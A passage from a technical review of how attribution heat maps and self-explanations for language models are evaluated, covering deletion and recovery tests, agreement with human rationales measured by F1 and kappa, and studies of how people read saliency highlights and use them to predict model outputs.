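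| Assignment chain | Share of tokens selected | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 3 parallel chains | 10, 10 | 13.6, 81.2 | 21.2, 83.4 | 69.8, 72.4 | 93.8 |
| 4 steps | 10, 10 | 25.3, 70.1 | 22.9, 70.5 | 75.5, 68.3 | 71.3 |
| 6 steps | 10, 20 | 20.2, 83.7 | 20.2, 84.6 | 65.9, 82.2 | 95.4 |
| 10 steps | 10, 30 | 15.5, 82.7 | 17.3, 77.3 | 51.4, 83.4 | 90.5 |

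In the original evaluation, FlashTrace recovers about three times as much as the better of the two older methods in every row. In the later evaluation, IFR averages 79.4 per cent, AttnLRP 79.0 and FlashTrace 76.6. FlashTrace had three repeats in the later evaluation instead of one, so the number of repeats didn't put it at a disadvantage.

The larger budgets help explain the last two rows. In the first two, however, both papers use a budget of 10 per cent, and IFR still goes from 13.6 to 81.2 and from 25.3 to 70.1. The target is also nominally the same, since Pan and colleagues averaged the baselines' scores over the answer tokens, and Liang and colleagues explained the answer tokens on this task.

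The list of tokens to choose from does differ in every row. Pan and colleagues ranked all the input tokens, including the question and instructions, while Liang and colleagues ranked only those in the passage. If an older method gives its highest scores to tokens in the question, those tokens fill the top tenth in the first evaluation and are absent from the second.

Two other results support this explanation. On the tasks that hide key-value sentences in a long text, Liang and colleagues kept the original selection of tokens. Their recovery figures on these tasks match the original ones to within rounding for IFR and to within about two points for FlashTrace. The large jumps appear only where the selection changed.

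The deletion scores also suggest that IFR ranked the question first and the assignments soon after. With four steps, IFR had a RISE of 0.102 in Pan and colleagues' own evaluation, slightly better than FlashTrace's 0.110. That would be surprising if IFR had really overlooked three-quarters of the assignments.

The explanation isn't proven, because neither paper scores the same run with both lists of tokens. The top tenth of a 1,024-token prompt is about 100 tokens, and for the explanation to hold, several dozen of them would need to come from outside the passage. Differences in how the two groups ran the older methods could also contribute. Anyone with the released examples could settle this by ranking one set of IFR scores twice, once with each list of tokens.

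If the choice of tokens is the cause, FlashTrace's advantage on this task is mostly that it keeps the question and instructions from crowding out the evidence. This helps someone reading a heat map of the whole prompt, but matters little to someone who already knows the evidence is in the passage and wants to find the right lines.

Another problem with the row for four steps is that all four methods score between 68 and 71 per cent in the later evaluation. This suggests that the assignments don't fit in a tenth of the passage and that every method is close to the maximum.

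HotpotQA shows a similar reversal. AttnLRP had the lowest recovery of six methods in the original evaluation. The later evaluation counted the questions for which a method found every supporting sentence within 30 per cent of the text. AttnLRP came first with 42 of 48, followed by IFR and DeltaTrace with 41 each and FlashTrace with 36. A lead of one question means little, but the reversal shows that a ranking of methods can depend on how the evaluators define recovery.

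### The prompt, the notes or both

A heat map that puts 90 per cent of the score on the notes may be correct, since the notes may well be the direct source of the answer. Scores for the notes help a reader who wants to know whether the model used its written reasoning, including whether the answer barely depends on a long calculation there. A lawyer checking which clause of a contract an answer is based on needs the scores for the prompt instead.

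Highlighting words only in the prompt can hide the step where an error occurred. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days, but the model copies it into its notes as 90 days and then answers 90. A method that traces the answer back through the notes would probably highlight the 30-day clause, and the reader may conclude from this that the answer is well founded. Two heat maps, one from the answer to the notes and one from the important notes to the prompt, would lead the reader to the miscopied number. The released software package, *flashtrace*, lets users choose the answer span, the reasoning span and the number of repeats, so they can inspect each stage separately on the Qwen and Llama models it supports.

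Errors like this are a good reason to test explanations on wrong answers. Pan and colleagues used only correctly answered examples for most of their tests because they thought flawed reasoning might add noise. Without that filter, FlashTrace still had a lower RISE than IFR on HotpotQA, 0.036 against 0.059 at 2,048 tokens. This result covers only one task, and the test doesn't measure whether the scores help anyone find the mistake.

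All these methods also work on one stored response. They can trace how the prompt affects the model's internal vectors while it reads its notes, and DeltaTrace can measure how much less likely the notes become without the prompt. None of them finds out what the model would have written instead. Its answer could have come by way of many different notes, and its full probability adds up all of them:

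$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{notes}} p(\text{notes} \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{notes})$$

A stored response contains one term of this sum. Deleting a prompt word may make the stored notes very unlikely while the model still reaches the same answer through different notes, as with "briefly" in the ferry example. Longer notes can be reworded in more ways, so this is a bigger problem for reasoning models than for models that give short answers.

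To measure how deleting a sentence affects the answer itself, one has to let the model reason again. For a prompt of 10 sentences, generating 20 new responses for each deletion and 20 for the intact prompt takes 220 responses. At the earlier estimate of 40 seconds for 5,000 tokens, this would take about two and a half hours one at a time, or several minutes in batches. Twenty responses per deletion are enough to detect a drop in an answer's frequency from 95 per cent to 20, but not to reliably distinguish 95 per cent from 85. A practical compromise is to pick out a few sentences with a fast method and test only those with new responses.

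## Whether the highlighted words are the ones people would choose

Plausibility is measured by comparing an explanation with the words people choose, whereas the deletion test compares it with the model's behaviour. The simplest method is to have people mark the words that justify an answer, then count how many of those words the explanation also ranks highly. Most of the evidence comes from classification and short programming tasks, because it is much easier to mark the reasons for a label than the reasons for an essay.

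### How researchers collect human rationales

The instructions annotators receive affect what their marks mean. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used film-review sentences from two earlier projects. In the first, online workers judged whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral and then marked the words that supported their choice. About eight people marked each of the 263 sentences. Brandl and Eberle discarded the marks of anyone who had chosen the wrong label, averaged the rest and kept the words that passed a threshold of one half. In the second project, two native speakers with linguistic training saw the correct label before marking anything. They were justifying an answer they had been given, and might have relied on other words to reach it themselves.

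ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, put several datasets with human rationales into a common format. It includes film reviews, FEVER (claims to check against a passage of evidence) and e-SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither). Studies of language models still take many of their texts from it.

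Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to create their own rationales for programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. Two of them, each with more than five years of Python experience, marked the important words in 1,138 task descriptions. After the first 20 tasks, they compared their labels and agreed on four kinds of keyword: data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "first" or "all". The labelling took 192 person-hours. The average description had 29.6 words, of which both programmers considered 7 important.

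### Turning overlap into a number

An example from *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows how the measures work. The sentences "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing" contradict each other, and the human rationale is "Five" and "ten". Fayyaz and colleagues asked three models to list the important words. Each list is a *self-explanation*, an explanation that a model writes about its own answer.

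Let $H$ be the set of words in the human rationale and $E$ the set in the explanation. Precision is the share of $E$ that is also in $H$, and recall is the share of $H$ that is also in $E$. F1 combines the two, and intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all the words in either set:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|H \cap E|}{|H| + |E|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

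| Model | Words listed | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Five children, ten children | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | children, ten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | children, playing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two sides agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

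$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Mistral's list and the human rationale both include two of the 13 words and both leave out nine. They therefore agree on 11 words, so $p_o$ is 0.85. Random lists of the same lengths would agree on 63 per cent of the words on average. Kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.37, which gives 0.58 when calculated from the unrounded figures. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

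Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa because F1 depends on how much text people mark. If the human rationale has $k$ of the $n$ words and the explanation also selects $k$, a random selection has an expected F1 of $k/n$, and kappa reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{F1} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

An F1 of 0.40 gives a kappa of 0.33 when people mark a tenth of the text, but only 0.10 when they mark a third.

Attribution methods score every word, so researchers must choose how many of the top-scoring words to count. Fayyaz and colleagues take as many as the human rationale contains. Kou and colleagues take the top 5, 10 or 20, which limits the F1 of even a perfect ranking. If the human rationale contains 7 words, the highest possible F1 is 83 per cent for the top 5, 82 per cent for the top 10 and 52 per cent for the top 20.

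Rank correlation avoids the cut-off by comparing whole orderings. But a human rationale has only two levels, marked and unmarked, while attribution scores usually all differ. In the example with 13 words, an explanation that ranks the two marked words, "Five" and "ten", at the top reaches a rank correlation of 0.63 if no two of its scores are equal. A correlation that looks mediocre may therefore be close to the highest possible.

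### How far people agree with one another

People often disagree about which words matter. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence from Wikipedia that supports or contradicts claims about climate change, and agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, gives no period or region, and one piece of evidence for judging it mentions bears without saying which kind.

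An explanation could score higher than 0.36, which is the score of a typical person. Suppose there is a true set of relevant words and each annotator departs from it independently. If each annotator's marks correlate with the true set at $r$, the marks of two annotators correlate at $r^2$. Kappa equals this correlation when both mark the same number of words, so a kappa of 0.36 implies that $r$ is 0.6. An explanation that found the true set exactly would then score 0.6 against one annotator and about 0.79 against the average of three, because averaging cancels some of the individual errors.

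The real limit is less definite, since annotators may share habits such as marking whole phrases, and a vague claim may have no correct set of words to mark. The four models that Brandl and Eberle tested scored between 0.12 and 0.24 on these texts, so the best model agreed less with the annotators' combined marks than the annotators agreed with one another. The comparison is rough because it counts only the evidence that the model classified correctly.

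Disagreement between annotators can't explain the low scores in programming. The two programmers reached a kappa of 0.73 on most of the tasks, and adding a third person's labels for 164 tasks gave a three-way agreement of 0.64. Some of this agreement comes from the list of keyword types the two programmers drew up together, so it partly measures how consistently they applied that list.

### Where agreement is good and where it is poor

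Agreement with people's word choices is highest on short texts with obvious keywords. Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. After each correct classification, they asked the model which words supported its answer. On the English film-review sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

They also used news articles that may contain signs of forced labour. One or two people had marked each article. The articles averaged 945 tokens, compared with 21 for the review sentences. Kappa was 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime and 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability. Words such as "hours" and "violence" identify the first two fairly directly. For abuse of vulnerability, the most frequently marked words were general ones such as "workers" and "labour", which appear throughout the collection.

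Fayyaz and colleagues compared self-explanations with attribution methods on the same texts. The table shows F1 in per cent, followed in brackets by an approximate kappa calculated from the formula above and the F1 of random words. MedicalBios is a set of 100 short biographies, and the model has to identify each person's medical profession.

| Explanation | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
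| Random words | 26.5 (0) | 33.9 (0) | 22.0 (0) |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient times input | 44.6 (0.25) | 35.3 (0.02) | 45.6 (0.30) |
| Llama-3-8B, self-explanation | 43.1 (0.23) | 28.8 (−0.08) | 60.0 (0.49) |
| Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, gradient times input | 49.2 (0.31) | 36.3 (0.04) | 46.7 (0.32) |
| Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, self-explanation | 30.0 (0.05) | 32.6 (−0.02) | 59.8 (0.48) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-explanation | 52.5 (0.35) | 43.2 (0.14) | 60.8 (0.50) |

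Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods usually agree with people better than self-explanations do, especially after fine-tuning (further training on the task). That holds for e-SNLI after fine-tuning, but on MedicalBios, Llama-3's self-explanations do clearly better. On FEVER, choosing words at random gives an F1 of about 35. The best attribution result there, gradient saliency on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, has an F1 of 40.4, or a kappa of about 0.10.

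Kou and colleagues tested twelve scoring methods on models that write code. The method that agreed best with the programmers on average, for the top 5 and top 10 words, replaces each word in turn with a suggestion from the language model BERT, has the tested model write the program again, and measures how much the program's text changes. Its agreement with the programmers stayed below 0.3 for all six models on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Its average F1 was 46, 51 and 52 per cent for the top 5, 10 and 20 words. Kou and colleagues treat an F1 below 60 per cent as a sign of little agreement, but if a description has 7 marked words, even a perfect ranking would score only about 52 per cent for the top 20. A perfect ranking would score over 80 per cent for the top 5 and top 10, so the method does fall short there.

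Their best single result came from CodeParrot, an old model that solved only 3.6 per cent of the tasks. The attention weights in its last layer had an F1 of 60.8 and an alpha of 0.48 for the top 10 words, so a model can evidently give weight to the words people would choose without being able to write the program. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the tasks but had the lowest agreement of the six models under BERT replacement.

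### From different words to a bad explanation

A low agreement score doesn't show by itself that an explanation is bad. The conclusion needs two further premises:

1. The explanation highlights different words from the ones people marked.
2. People marked all the words that are relevant to the answer.
3. The model based its answer on the words that are relevant to people.
4. The explanation therefore misreports what the model relied on.

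Premise 3 is the weakest. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility and should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness. If a model reasons differently from people, a faithful account of its reasoning should differ from a person's explanation, as in the earlier example of the stray comma. If a model identified forced-labour articles mainly by their news agency, a heat map highlighting "Reuters" would agree poorly with the annotators, and that disagreement would be a useful warning about the model.

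Kou and colleagues instead conclude from the same kind of mismatch that language models do not reason about programming tasks as programmers do. They have to assume that the scores accurately measure how much the model relies on each word. Someone who concludes that the explanation is bad has to assume that the model reasons as people do. The same mismatch can't support both conclusions, because each depends on an assumption that the other rejects.

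Premise 2 fails when annotators stop after marking enough words to justify the answer. In one MedicalBios text, the human rationale for "surgeon" consists of "surgical training" and "MRCS", a British surgical qualification. GPT-4 Turbo also listed "SpR", a British training grade for hospital doctors. "SpR" counts as an error in the F1 score, although a person who knew the abbreviation would probably accept it as further evidence.

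Plausibility still matters for some purposes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the application should decide whether an explanation needs to be plausible or faithful. A tutor showing a pupil which words of a review express disapproval can use a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. A bank checking whether a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's postcode needs a faithful one.

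### Experiments that can separate the causes

The highlighted words can differ from the ones people marked because the method misidentifies the words the model used, because the model uses different evidence, or because the annotators left relevant words unmarked. Deleting words helps tell these cases apart if the test covers the words on which the explanation and the annotators differ. One run deletes the words that only the annotators marked, another deletes the words that only the explanation highlighted, and a third deletes the same number of random words for comparison.

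| Deleting words that only people marked | Deleting words that only the explanation highlighted | Likely reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Little effect | The method missed words that the model used |
| Little effect | Large effect | The model used evidence that the annotators did not mark |
| Large effect | Large effect | Each side found only part of the evidence |
| Little effect | Little effect | The words don't matter, or others can replace them |

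If the extra words have a large effect, researchers can show them to new annotators. People would probably accept "SpR" as a sign that someone is a doctor, which would mean the original rationale was incomplete. If they reject a word such as "Reuters", the model is using evidence that people wouldn't.

Fayyaz and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which they masked each complete set of words and counted how often the predicted label changed. These are their results after fine-tuning, in per cent.

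| Masked words | e-SNLI: Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 | MedicalBios: Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 50.0, 50.0, 51.0 | 14.2, 20.4, 22.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.3, 46.0, 46.0 | 16.8, 16.8, 18.8 |
| Self-explanation | 16.3, 33.0, 22.3 | 8.9, 14.2, 16.1 |
| Random words | 27.0, 26.7, 28.3 | 2.7, 5.3, 0.9 |
| All words | 68.7, 57.3, 81.3 | 85.0, 72.6, 73.2 |

On e-SNLI, masking the human rationale changes the label about half the time, more often than masking the words that gradient times input selects. The models clearly use the words that people marked, so a difference in reasoning explains at most part of the mismatch there. The gradient method probably misses some of the words that matter. But about half of the words it selects are also in the human rationale, and these shared words may account for most of its effect. Masking only the words on which the two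 sets differ would settle the question.

The rationales in MedicalBios seem more likely to be incomplete. Masking every marked word changes the label in at most 22 per cent of cases, while masking the whole text changes it in 73 to 85 per cent, so other words in the biography can usually support the same answer. An explanation that spreads its scores over those words may be faithful and still have a low F1.

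The test works only if the model's answer depends on the text. Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama-2 gave the same e-SNLI label almost regardless of the input, and masking every word never changed it. Yet gradient saliency on Mistral scored an F1 of 46.5 against the human rationales, well above the 26.5 for random words. The saliency scores explain the probability of the correct label, which can change without changing the model's answer. Even so, the highlighted words can match human choices fairly well when the text did not determine the answer.

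In another experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues kept the method and the annotations fixed while fine-tuning their models on FEVER. Agreement between gradient times input and the human rationales rose with accuracy. Over ten rounds of training, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. Since only the models changed, part of the original mismatch probably came from models that weren't yet using the relevant evidence. However, agreement rose only slightly for Llama-3, and training may also have changed how well gradients reflect a model's reliance on a word.

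Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have developed a way of reasoning unlike that of programmers, because its F1 for the top 5 words under BERT replacement was only 30.0 per cent, while the other models scored 44 to 47. That suggestion depends on the scoring method, since with a sampled version of Shapley values GPT-4 scored 31.7 per cent, slightly above the others' 30.0 to 31.4. BERT replacement may also be unsuited to GPT-4, because it compares the text of two programs and counts a program with renamed variables as different even if it does the same thing.

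Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs to see whether mismatches could account for the errors, and judged that the BERT-replacement scores could explain 57 of them. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but no word in "followed by zero or more" had a high score, and the program required at least one "b". In 25 of the 57 cases, the model had given weight to the right word but misinterpreted it, as when it computed a factorial instead of a Bell number. In the other 32, or 15 per cent of the 211, an important word had a low score. The analysis covers only incorrect programs, so it doesn't show how often an important word has a low score and the program is still correct.

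The most direct check is to plant a cue whose influence is known. One could add a meaningless word to every positive review in the training data, remove the other signs of sentiment, and train the model until it classifies well. The model then has to rely on the planted word, so a faithful method must highlight it, whether or not a person would. Huang and colleagues describe such evaluations but couldn't run them on ChatGPT because they could use it only through an interface. A method that passes this test might still fail on subtler evidence, since a planted word is usually a much clearer signal than anything in ordinary text.

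### Asking the model which words mattered

Self-explanations take little extra computation and often agree well with human rationales. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that these explanations are still not based on how the model produced its answer, because writing them is just another run of the model. A gradient, by contrast, is calculated from the computation that produced the answer.

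The argument shows only that a self-explanation can be wrong. When the request for an explanation follows the answer in the same conversation, the model can attend to the vectors it computed for the prompt and the answer, which could contain information about what influenced the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information or just lists words that people usually cite.

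Randl and colleagues think the models imitate people. Besides the food-recall notices mentioned earlier, they had the same small models classify extracts from film reviews. On both tasks, self-explanations correlated better with human marks than gradient or attention scores did. On the film reviews, the self-explanations showed no correlation with gradient or attention scores. Masking the words in the self-explanations affected the predictions, but so did masking the words that people had marked. A model that lists the words a person would choose can therefore pass a deletion test whenever those words also influence its answer.

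Fayyaz and colleagues report worse results for self-explanations. On e-SNLI, masking the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named changed the label less often than masking random words. Brandl and Eberle conclude instead that self-explanations identify influential words better than attribution methods do, but their procedure favored self-explanations. Because a self-explanation is an unordered list, they ordered its words by testing which deletions most lowered the model's preference for the correct answer. For the attribution methods, they used the rankings those methods produced. When they deleted the self-explanation's words in random order, the sharp early drop in that preference disappeared.

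Attribution methods also scored lower in that test because their top words often came from outside the article, such as the special token that marks the start of the text. The model may well need that token to work normally, but it has nothing to do with forced labour. Ranking only the words of the article would make the comparison fairer.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* scores the prompt words once for the model's answer and again for the explanation the model wrote afterwards, then compares the two rankings without asking people. For two Llama models on multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. Fine-tuning a model to write more consistent explanations improved the correlation for the attribution method used in training, but not for the other method. Explanations thus draw only partly on the same words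 as the answers, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the attribution method.

Larger models seem more likely to pick the words people would choose. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review or a sentence pair, edited the text as little as possible to change its own prediction, and then classified the edited version. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that changed the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points. The share of edits that fell on words in the human rationale also rose with size (correlation 0.78).

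When Kalyvas and colleagues had the model identify the key words before editing them, more of the edits fell on words that people had marked, but fewer edits changed the prediction. A prompt that brings an explanation closer to the words people choose can therefore make it less faithful.

An edit can fail even when the model picked the right words. Randl and colleagues found that, in the food-recall notices, Llama 3 often replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli". "Salmonella" was the decisive word, but the label stayed the same because both bacteria are biological hazards.

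Successful edits are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would change the prediction of almost any competent sentiment classifier, so a large model could succeed by using general knowledge of film reviews rather than knowledge of its own workings. Kalyvas and colleagues used the same model for all three stages, so their results fit either explanation. Having a different model of similar ability write the edits would help to distinguish the two. If those edits changed the original model's prediction just as often, the original model's success would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

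## Whether people read the highlights correctly and learn from them

Researchers can compare highlighted words with human rationales without showing the explanation to anyone. An explanation can also fit human reasoning in another sense, by improving a reader's understanding. For this, the reader must interpret the scores correctly, work out from them how the model behaves, and use that knowledge when deciding whether to trust an answer. People may interpret a heat map correctly and still learn nothing useful from it.

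### Reading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read heat maps in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with a red background behind each word. The workers took a stronger red to mean that the word was more important to a model that classifies sentiment. They rated the importance of one random word per sentence to the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

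The colours were random and had no connection with a word's length or meaning, so anyone who read only the colours would give long and short words the same ratings on average.

Schuff and colleagues analysed about 7,400 ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, a kind of regression for rating scales. It treats each rating as the visible result of an underlying perceived importance $r^*$, which is a sum of separate influences:

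$$r^* = s_1(\text{colour}) + s_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

Each $s$ is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so a factor's influence can rise and then fall. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for people who rate everything highly and for sentences that tend to get high ratings. Cut-off points divide $r^*$ into the seven possible ratings. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors.

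Colour had by far the largest influence on ratings. But for words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually during the experiment.

Strongly positive or negative words also received higher ratings than neutral ones. This suggests that people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would matter. Readers might therefore discount a faithful heat map of a model that relied on a stray comma, even though they would want to find that kind of fault.

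Some of this may be distrust rather than misreading. The question was about the model, not the colour, so someone who suspects an explanation is imperfect could reasonably consider the word's meaning too.

The word-length effect appeared again when 25 German speakers rated words for a supposed fact-checking model, and when 60 other people saw real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. In the German study, capital letters also raised the ratings, with an estimated effect of 0.41 on the underlying scale for an initial capital (standard error 0.12). If that scale is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, an initial capital would raise the share of people who rate a word above 4 from, for example, 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

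*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the F statistic for each factor in the two English experiments with random colours. A larger F means clearer evidence that the factor affects ratings, but F doesn't measure the effect in points on the rating scale.

| Factor | Reviews, 50 people | Wikipedia, 64 people |
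|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | 4.4 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Positive or negative meaning | 1.6 | not tested |

People can evidently tell a dark word from a pale one. The distortions matter more when two words have similar colours, because a difference in length could then change which one seems more important.

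### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. In a sentence about a company based in New York, a dark "New" might make "York" seem important too. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if a grammatical analysis grouped them and they occurred together unusually often in a large body of text.

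With random colours, the word to the left affected how important the rated word seemed in two opposite ways. When both words belonged to the same phrase, a darker left-hand word tended to make the rated word seem more important, provided the rated word had a medium colour. When the two were unrelated, a darker left-hand word made the rated word seem less important by contrast.

These effects are much less certain than the effect of word length. The p-values were 0.002 for unrelated words on the left, 0.038 for words on the left in the same phrase, 0.049 for unrelated words on the right and 0.578 for words on the right in the same phrase. Only the first is below 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction for four tests. The largest of the four F statistics was 1.5.

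In a second experiment, 36 people saw Shapley values for a real fact-checking model. Neighbouring words again influenced the ratings, but the pattern changed, and words to the right in the same phrase now had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof that such effects exist, limited to English text and coloured words. That seems right, since the direction of the effect isn't stable enough to correct for.

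### Predicting what the model will do

Reading a score correctly doesn't mean understanding the model. A simulation test measures understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, with and without explanations. In a *forward* test, they study some explained examples and then predict the output for new inputs. In a *counterfactual* test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do after someone edits the input. The effect of the explanation is the change in accuracy:

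$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models either classified sentences from film reviews or used census records to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. The students made 2,166 predictions.

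Several precautions kept participants from succeeding for the wrong reasons. In the forward test, the explained examples were different from the test inputs, because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. The model was correct on half of the test inputs and incorrect on the other half, so guessing the true label would match the model's output only half the time. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, as a baseline.

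Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. LIME showed five words or record fields with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, for example that the presence of a certain word almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method showed a similar training example and up to six important words. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that would change the output, and the composite method combined the other four. The changes in accuracy follow, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

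| Method | Film reviews (baseline 62.7%) | Census records (baseline 70.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records gave a clear improvement, probably because every record has the same fields. What a student learns about education or age from one record applies to the next, whereas the words that decided one review may not appear in another. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, but no method clearly improved forward predictions.

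The intervals for text are wide. LIME could have raised accuracy by as much as 10 points or lowered it by as much as 8, so the experiment doesn't show that word scores are useless, but it does rule out a very large benefit for students in this setting. Part of any gain could also come from practice, because the students saw the same inputs twice.

One pair of examples shows when word scores can help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made two smaller changes. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a small negative weight to "sucks", so a reader could infer that the rating would stay positive. With LIME or prototype explanations, people got five of six predictions right, up from three.

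In another case, the edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the output changed to negative. LIME had given every listed word a weight below 0.04, so readers had no reason to think from the explanation that these words mattered. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods on both kinds of data, including film reviews, where it barely changed accuracy. On reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction, so people may rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't help them predict correctly.

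### Guessing the label from a few words

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an easier task, which allowed a larger experiment. The researchers took 100 film reviews and 100 news items that a small language model had classified correctly. They showed workers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words of each text and replaced the rest with dots. The workers chose a label or "I don't know". Five people judged each version, and a text counted as recognised if the true label received more votes than any other choice. The table gives the percentage of texts recognised for two of the seven methods and for random words.

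| Words shown | Reviews: integrated gradients | Reviews: LIME | Reviews: random | News: integrated gradients | News: LIME | News: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 30 | 25 | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| 10 | 81 | 28 | 42 | 81 | 61 | 57 |
| 20 | 87 | 47 | 41 | 87 | 69 | 70 |
| 30 | 80 | 48 | 55 | 79 | 82 | 77 |
| 40 | 87 | 44 | 54 | 80 | 75 | 73 |

Five words from integrated gradients were enough for people to recognise the label of about three-quarters of the texts, and going from 20 words to 40 brought no improvement. For 28 of the 100 reviews, people recognised the label from a shorter list but not from a longer one. For one negative review, they succeeded with 5 and 10 words but failed with 20, 30 and 40, perhaps because the longer lists included "well". Each worker saw a text only once, so different people judged the shorter and longer lists, and some of these reversals may be due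 to chance.

The task measures whether the words convey the label to a person, and nobody had to predict the model's output. Since the model was right about every text in this experiment, a worker who understood film reviews could score 100 per cent without knowing anything about the model. A program that highlighted words such as "awful" and "superb" from a dictionary, without running the model, would probably do well too.

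Lu and colleagues then recruited another 400 workers for texts that the model had misclassified. With five words from integrated gradients, people recognised the true label of only 21 per cent of the reviews, close to the 19 per cent for random words. The low figure could be a good result for the explanation, because words that show why the model made a mistake should lead readers to the same mistake. But it could also mean that the words were uninformative and people chose "I don't know". Counting how often workers chose the model's label would show which of these happened.

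The results for LIME also suggest that conveying a label to readers is different from finding the words that influenced the model. LIME scored about as badly as random words on reviews, yet it came first in earlier published deletion tests and in tests that kept only the highlighted words. This comparison is suggestive at best, because those tests used different experimental settings and Lu and colleagues ran LIME with default settings, which may sample too few altered texts for long reviews.

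### Checking and debugging answers

Most people who use a chatbot can see its output, so they need to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlights help with that decision. In its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model marks important facts in the question and uses matching marks where its written reasoning refers to them. These highlights are closer to a self-explanation than to attribution scores, but they look similar to the reader, who sees coloured phrases that connect the answer to the prompt.

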